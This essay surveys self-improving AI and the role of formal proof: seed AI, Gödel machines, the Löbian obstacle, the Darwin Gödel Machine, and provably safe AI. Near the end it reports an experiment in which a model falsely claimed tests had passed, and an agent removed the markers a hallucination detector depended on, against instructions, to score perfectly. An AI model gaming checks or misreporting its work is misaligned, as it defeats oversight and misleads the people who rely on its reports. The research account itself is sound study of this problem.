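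DeMillo and Lipton are right that people must do some of the checking, but that doesn't mean people must read the proofs. Checking the statement, the model and the checker is a much better use of their time, and the regress of checking the checker is less serious when several independently written checkers agree. The Collatz episode depended on the kind of public criticism that DeMillo and Lipton value, since one person published the false proof and another traced the bug.

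That criticism is more likely to catch errors in proofs of famous theorems than in proofs of obscure ones. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture would have been sensational, so people had good reason to look for a mistake. A bogus proof that some parser never crashes would surprise nobody and could go unexamined for years. Verified software is therefore still worth fuzzing, because even one crash that the theorem rules out would reveal an error in the trusted base.

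## Code understanding in self-improving systems

An AI system that rewrites its own code starts from a program that somebody else wrote. The system's core is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers called weights. The software around the network consists of the code that trains and runs it, the routines that do its arithmetic on graphics processors, the compiler, the operating system, and the tools through which the network acts. Nearly all of this software is imperative, so a change to one part can alter what another part does.

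Suppose a training program copies the weights before each update, and a self-improving system removes the copy to save time. If another routine restores the old weights whenever an update makes the network worse, it will now leave the new weights in place, because the names for the old and new weights refer to the same memory. To make the change safely, the system has to find that routine and understand what it is for. It can then try to prove that a change is good, or make the change and test the result.

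### Seed AI

In a 2002 essay, Yudkowsky used "seed AI" to mean an AI designed to understand, modify and improve itself. The weaker such a system is, the smaller the parts of itself it can understand, so it would start with small components for which its programmers had supplied a simple, clear measure of success. A better component might make the whole system slightly more capable, which could let it improve other components or improve the same one further. In human culture, by contrast, knowledge accumulates while the brains that produce it stay much the same.

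Yudkowsky described four stages in how well such a system might understand code.

| Stage | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Rewrite code without changing the algorithm, as an optimising compiler does |
| 2 | Change an algorithm to suit a simple idea of what the code is for |
| 3 | Connect a simple measure of usefulness to particular algorithms, and so invent and test new ones |
| 4 | Connect an idea of intelligence as a whole to its own source code, and add processes that contribute to it in new ways |

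The example for the second stage is a stack, a collection from which one always removes the newest item. A program can store a stack as an array or as a linked list, and the system would have to work out the specification that the two versions share. No AI could do this in 2002, but current models can write checkable proofs that two differently written programs are equivalent, at least for small programs.

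Yudkowsky did not expect a system without intelligence to bootstrap itself, and thought the programmers would do most of the work in the early stages. Early gains can also run out. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of an optimising compiler applied to its own code. The first application might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more it would stop improving, because the faster compiler is no better at finding optimisations.

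### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a system that changes its code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Its program has two parts, a problem solver that deals with the outside world and a proof searcher that looks for improvements. The system can rewrite both.

The machine's goal is a utility function, for example the total reward it can expect from the current time t until the end of its life at time T:

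u = expected value of r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T).

The initial program contains axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards and costs, the utility function, the machine's starting state and whatever the designers know about the environment. The starting state includes the program's own text. This is not circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.

One of Schmidhuber's example axioms concerns the instruction pointer, the part of a processor that holds the address of the next instruction. Writing IP(t) for that address at time t, and J(t) for a bit that is 1 when the program should jump elsewhere, it amounts to this:

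if 0 < IP(t) < 2⁶⁴ − 1 and J(t) = 0, then IP(t + 1) = IP(t) + 1.

The upper limit excludes overflow, and the condition on J excludes jumps, which need separate axioms. A full set of hardware axioms would resemble the processor models used in the machine-level proofs about existing libraries.

The proof searcher runs many small programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs. A technique can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference, or recording part of the machine's current state as an observed fact. This restriction prevents techniques from inserting invalid steps, as the kernel does in a proof assistant.

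The searcher assigns each technique a probability P in advance and then works in phases, giving each technique up to 2ⁱ·P steps in phase i. A technique with P = 1/8, for example, gets up to 128 steps in phase 10. Schmidhuber proves that this search is as fast as the best technique, up to a constant factor of about 1/P. But the constant can be enormous. If there are 10 possible instructions, a technique 20 instructions long might have a probability of 10⁻²⁰. The searcher could take about 10²⁰ steps before it first runs that technique, which is more than 3,000 years at a billion steps a second.

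Schmidhuber's design does not depend on this proof searcher, and a language model that writes proofs would be far better. Finding proofs is therefore a less serious obstacle than it was in 2003, but it is just as hard as before to state what the machine should prove and to supply true axioms about the world.

### When the machine rewrites itself

A proof technique can also propose a new program. The machine switches to it only after proving a target theorem, which in simplified form is

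u(switch at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁).

The time t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time. If the machine finds a proof early enough, it waits until t₁ has passed and then hands control to the new program. The new program may change anything except a few values reserved for the hardware. It may change the utility function, but only if the change is an improvement according to the old function.

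Schmidhuber's optimality theorem states that, if the axioms are consistent, switching is better than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. The proof is short because the option of not switching already includes everything the machine might find later. Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 unit of reward per step. A new program would earn 2 per step but never search again, for a total of 2,000. If continuing the search would find a program earning 3 per step after 100 steps, waiting would earn 100 + 2,700 = 2,800. The target theorem, which states that switching now earns more than not switching, is then false, so a machine with true axioms cannot prove it.

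This also makes target theorems hard to prove, since the machine must bound the value of all its possible later discoveries. The proof is easier when the two futures are nearly alike. In Schmidhuber's example, a change doubles the speed of one subroutine in the proof searcher, and the machine can prove that the change is worth the brief interruption without calculating the utility of either future.

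"Optimal" here means optimal relative to the axioms, the utility function and the initial searcher. Schmidhuber states that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, either because no proof exists or because it lacks the time or memory to find one. In some environments it can never prove a target theorem, and in others the best provable change makes it less intelligent. For instance, if repeating one simple action earns the most reward, the machine may delete its own proof searcher.

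### The Löbian obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) identifies a problem for agents that approve successors much like themselves. Suppose an agent acts only when a proof system T proves that the action is safe, and it wants to hand control to a faster version that follows the same rule. The agent cannot foresee every action of the new version, so it needs the general principle that if T proves an action is safe, then the action is safe. T cannot prove this principle unless it can prove that every action is safe.

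*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) says that a proof system cannot trust itself "except when it already knows the answer". The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, which states that if a proof system T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T already proves φ.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself. L means "if T proves L, then φ".

1. If T proves L, then T can also prove that it has done so. Together with L, this gives φ. T can reproduce this argument, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
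2. Suppose T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Combined with step 1, this gives "if T proves L, then φ", which is L itself.
3. T has therefore proved L, so by step 1 it also proves φ.

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system than its own, because the stronger system can prove that the weaker one is sound. But each rewrite leaves the agent with a weaker system. In a chain of ten systems where each can prove only that the one below it is sound, an agent that starts with the strongest can be rewritten at most nine times.

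One reply is to limit what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting it prove theorems but not act, or restricting which parts of its own code the machine may rewrite. These limits remove some of the Gödel machine's freedom, but they resemble how people already run AI agents.

Another approach is to change the logic. Löb's proof assumes that a reasoner knows the consequences of what it knows, knows that it knows them, and knows everything it can prove. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard models of knowledge and belief become contradictory when combined with self-referring sentences, and proposes two logics that avoid these contradictions.

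Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the obstacle altogether. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits this observation to Stuart Armstrong and sketches some results based on it. In one, an agent chooses its whole plan in advance. For any plan that involves self-modification, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without it, so if utility depends only on outward behaviour, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

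Demski and colleagues call this result unsatisfying, because the agent never has to trust any later reasoning. The assumption about utility is also awkward for self-improvement, because under it a rewrite that gives the same answers with half the computing power would have no value, and the Gödel machine is most likely to prove that kind of change useful.

In practice, engineers avoid the obstacle by assuming that their proof checker is sound. People could likewise require every new version of an AI system to pass the same fixed checker, and no version would have to prove that the checker is sound. The obstacle returns only if people let the system replace the checker.

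### Testing changes instead of proving them

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) test changes to an AI system instead of requiring a proof that they will help. They argue that such a proof is impossible in practice for most changes. Giving a coding agent another tool, for example, may help or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained.

One self-improving system starts with a single simple coding agent, made of a Python program and a language model with fixed weights. The agent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its program. The resulting agent joins an archive if it runs and can still edit code. Each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working descendants, though every agent has some chance of being picked.

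After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20% for the original. Every agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the gain came entirely from changes to the program around the model. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent that scored 30.7% had scored 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search. Its lower score on the full set shows how picking the best of many noisy results exaggerates progress. The SWE-bench score may be somewhat inflated for the same reason, because the test tasks included those used in the search.

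The improvements carried over to Polyglot, where the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9%, about twice the original agent's score. The archive also mattered, because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their own parents, and a system that always built on its current best would have abandoned that line. Progress slowed early when Zhang and colleagues kept using the original agent to write the changes.

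One successful change gave the agent a tool for replacing a piece of text in a file. In outline, it works like this:

```
n := number of times the old text occurs in the file;
if n = 1 then replace the old text with the new text
else report an error and leave the file alone
```

The change came with tests for text that occurs once, several times and not at all. But the program counts with a standard Python function that ignores overlapping occurrences. The function counts one "ana" in "banana", although it occurs at two positions, so the tool would replace the first without reporting that the request was ambiguous. An attempt to prove that the tool edits a file only when the old text occurs at exactly one position would fail on this case. The bug rarely matters in practice, and the benchmark, unlike the proof, measures whether the tool makes the agent better at programming.

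### A perfect score without a solution

A more serious failure occurred when Zhang and colleagues used the system to reduce how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet made up tool results in long conversations. For instance, Claude might report that all the tests had passed when it had not run any.

To detect imitated tool calls, the agent's program added special markers to its records whenever it really used a tool. If the model produced these markers in its own text, it was imitating a tool call. Each agent received a score of up to 2, depending on how well it avoided such imitations and whether it really used its tools.

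One agent scored 1.67 by finding ways to filter out imitated tool calls. Another reached 2.0 after only two changes by removing the markers from the records, although it had been told not to change them. The model could still invent tool results, but it had no markers to copy, so the detector missed them. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and report that such cheating was more common when the code was not hidden.

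A proof that the agent would score 2.0 could have been valid. The experiment needed a different specification, one requiring the program to record every tool call with its marker. The edit violated that requirement, and a person reading the code could have seen this without a formal proof.

### Later systems

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from the Saudi university KAUST, judges an agent by the results of all its descendants, because a high score does not show that the agent will produce good successors. It may rank an agent that scores 35% and has strong descendants above one that scores 40% and has weak ones. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the machine's designers proved that knowing the true value of this measure would, under certain assumptions, be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate the value from tests.

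Other systems change more of themselves or change at different times. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools while it works on a task. This timing makes changes harder to review before they take effect.

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed procedure to decide what an agent should change next. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) made this procedure part of the code that the agent can edit. The new version matched its predecessor's gains on Polyglot and improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, where the older method did poorly without customisation. Some agents gave themselves a permanent memory and a record of past performance. These changes also helped when the agents switched to a new task, grading mathematical solutions.

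Even there, the language models and the tests stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. The study does not claim to show improvement that accelerates or continues without limit.

### Is self-modification needed at all?

A system can be generally intelligent without rewriting itself. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that one fixed program can simulate a self-improving agent and all its edits if it has access to the same outside resources. Rewriting can make a system faster or change which solutions it finds in the time available, but it cannot make an undecidable problem decidable.

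The history of language models also supports the objection. The first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine could already program, a skill it had learned from training that people designed.

The objection weakens the case for letting an AI system modify itself much more than the case for teaching it to understand existing code. Weston and Foerster (2025) argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that building systems that do AI research with people is a safer and more achievable goal than building systems that improve on their own. When a system helps people change training code, both it and the people still need to know what each change will do.

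### Behaviour that the code does not determine

The Darwin Gödel Machine also illustrates how much an agent's performance depends on the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues ran the program of the best SWE-bench agent with other language models. It solved 59.5% of the tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 33% with o3-mini. No one could have predicted this difference from a theorem about the program alone.

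A proof about the code that runs a neural network can show that the code multiplies and adds the weights correctly, but not that the network's answers are true or that it will not cheat on a test. In principle, one can treat the weights as part of the program and prove things about both together. But this requires defining "true" or "cheating" as a property of long lists of numbers, and for most such ideas nobody knows how to do that.

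"Improvement" is hard to specify even without the weights. Yampolskiy points out that a general-purpose system may get better in one area and worse in another, so it is unclear whether the new version is better overall. This happened on a small scale with the Darwin Gödel Machine. When its search used only Python tasks, the best agent did slightly better on Python and worse on other languages than an agent evolved on tasks in all the languages. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on what people want to use the agent for.

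Some improvements have exact specifications. For example, a new routine may have to return the same result as the old one for every input while using fewer instructions. Such changes belong to the first of Yudkowsky's four stages, or to the second if the algorithm also changes. Proof is most useful for changes of this kind.

### Proof as a basis for AI safety

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that people should build powerful AI systems that provably meet human requirements. AI would help find the proofs, and research into the inner workings of neural networks would help turn what the networks have learned into verifiable code. They considered this the only path to guaranteed control, reasoning that even a very intelligent system cannot do what is mathematically impossible.

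*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, set out a broader framework with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or other checkable evidence that the system meets the specification in that model.

A simple case shows how this could work without any proof about the weights. Suppose a neural network controls a pump that fills a tank, and the water must never rise above 100 cm. In the world model, one minute of pumping raises the level by at most 2 cm, and otherwise the level never rises. A small program lets the pump run for the next minute only if the level is 98 cm or less. "The level is at most 100 cm" is then an invariant whatever the network requests, so one has to verify only the small program.

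Critics such as Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), reply that the proof applies only to the model of the tank. If the model leaves out rain, the real tank can overflow even though the theorem is valid. Engineers can measure a tank's inflow and allow a margin, but nobody has a comparably reliable model of what happens when an AI system talks to millions of people or designs new molecules, and it seems unlikely that anyone will have one soon.

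The critics are right about such systems, at least for now. But the tank example shows that a limited guarantee can be useful, and it suggests that others may be found where a network can act only through a small piece of ordinary software.

### What people can verify now

Routines for graphics processors are an obvious candidate for verification, because engineers constantly rewrite them for speed and usually have a slow, simple version to compare them with. "The same result" needs a careful definition, however, because floating-point arithmetic rounds to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the answer. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, whereas (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A fast routine that adds numbers in a different order may therefore fail a test for exact equality while being as accurate as the original. A useful theorem would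 show that the two routines agree in exact arithmetic and put a bound on the rounding error.

The program that connects a model to its tools is another candidate, and formalising one has already led to Boris Cherny's 16 bug fixes.

A sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, is especially suitable for verification. Its specification does not include what the program inside is trying to do, so the proof does not depend on the model's weights. The proofs about the seL4 microkernel show that people can verify the core of such a system. Zhang and colleagues ran all their agents in sandboxes with time limits. A proof about a sandbox covers only the access the sandbox is meant to block, so it offers no protection if someone mistakenly gives the program a network connection.

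Proof checkers are further along. An AI system has already helped build and verify con-leche, a new Lean kernel that could check later AI systems.

Zhang and colleagues suggest giving a self-improving system a part it cannot modify, which would evaluate the rest and could halt it. Verification could show that no edit by the agent can reach this part. In the experiment with the markers, the researchers would have had to protect both the detector and the code that recorded the tool calls, which was in the agent's own program.
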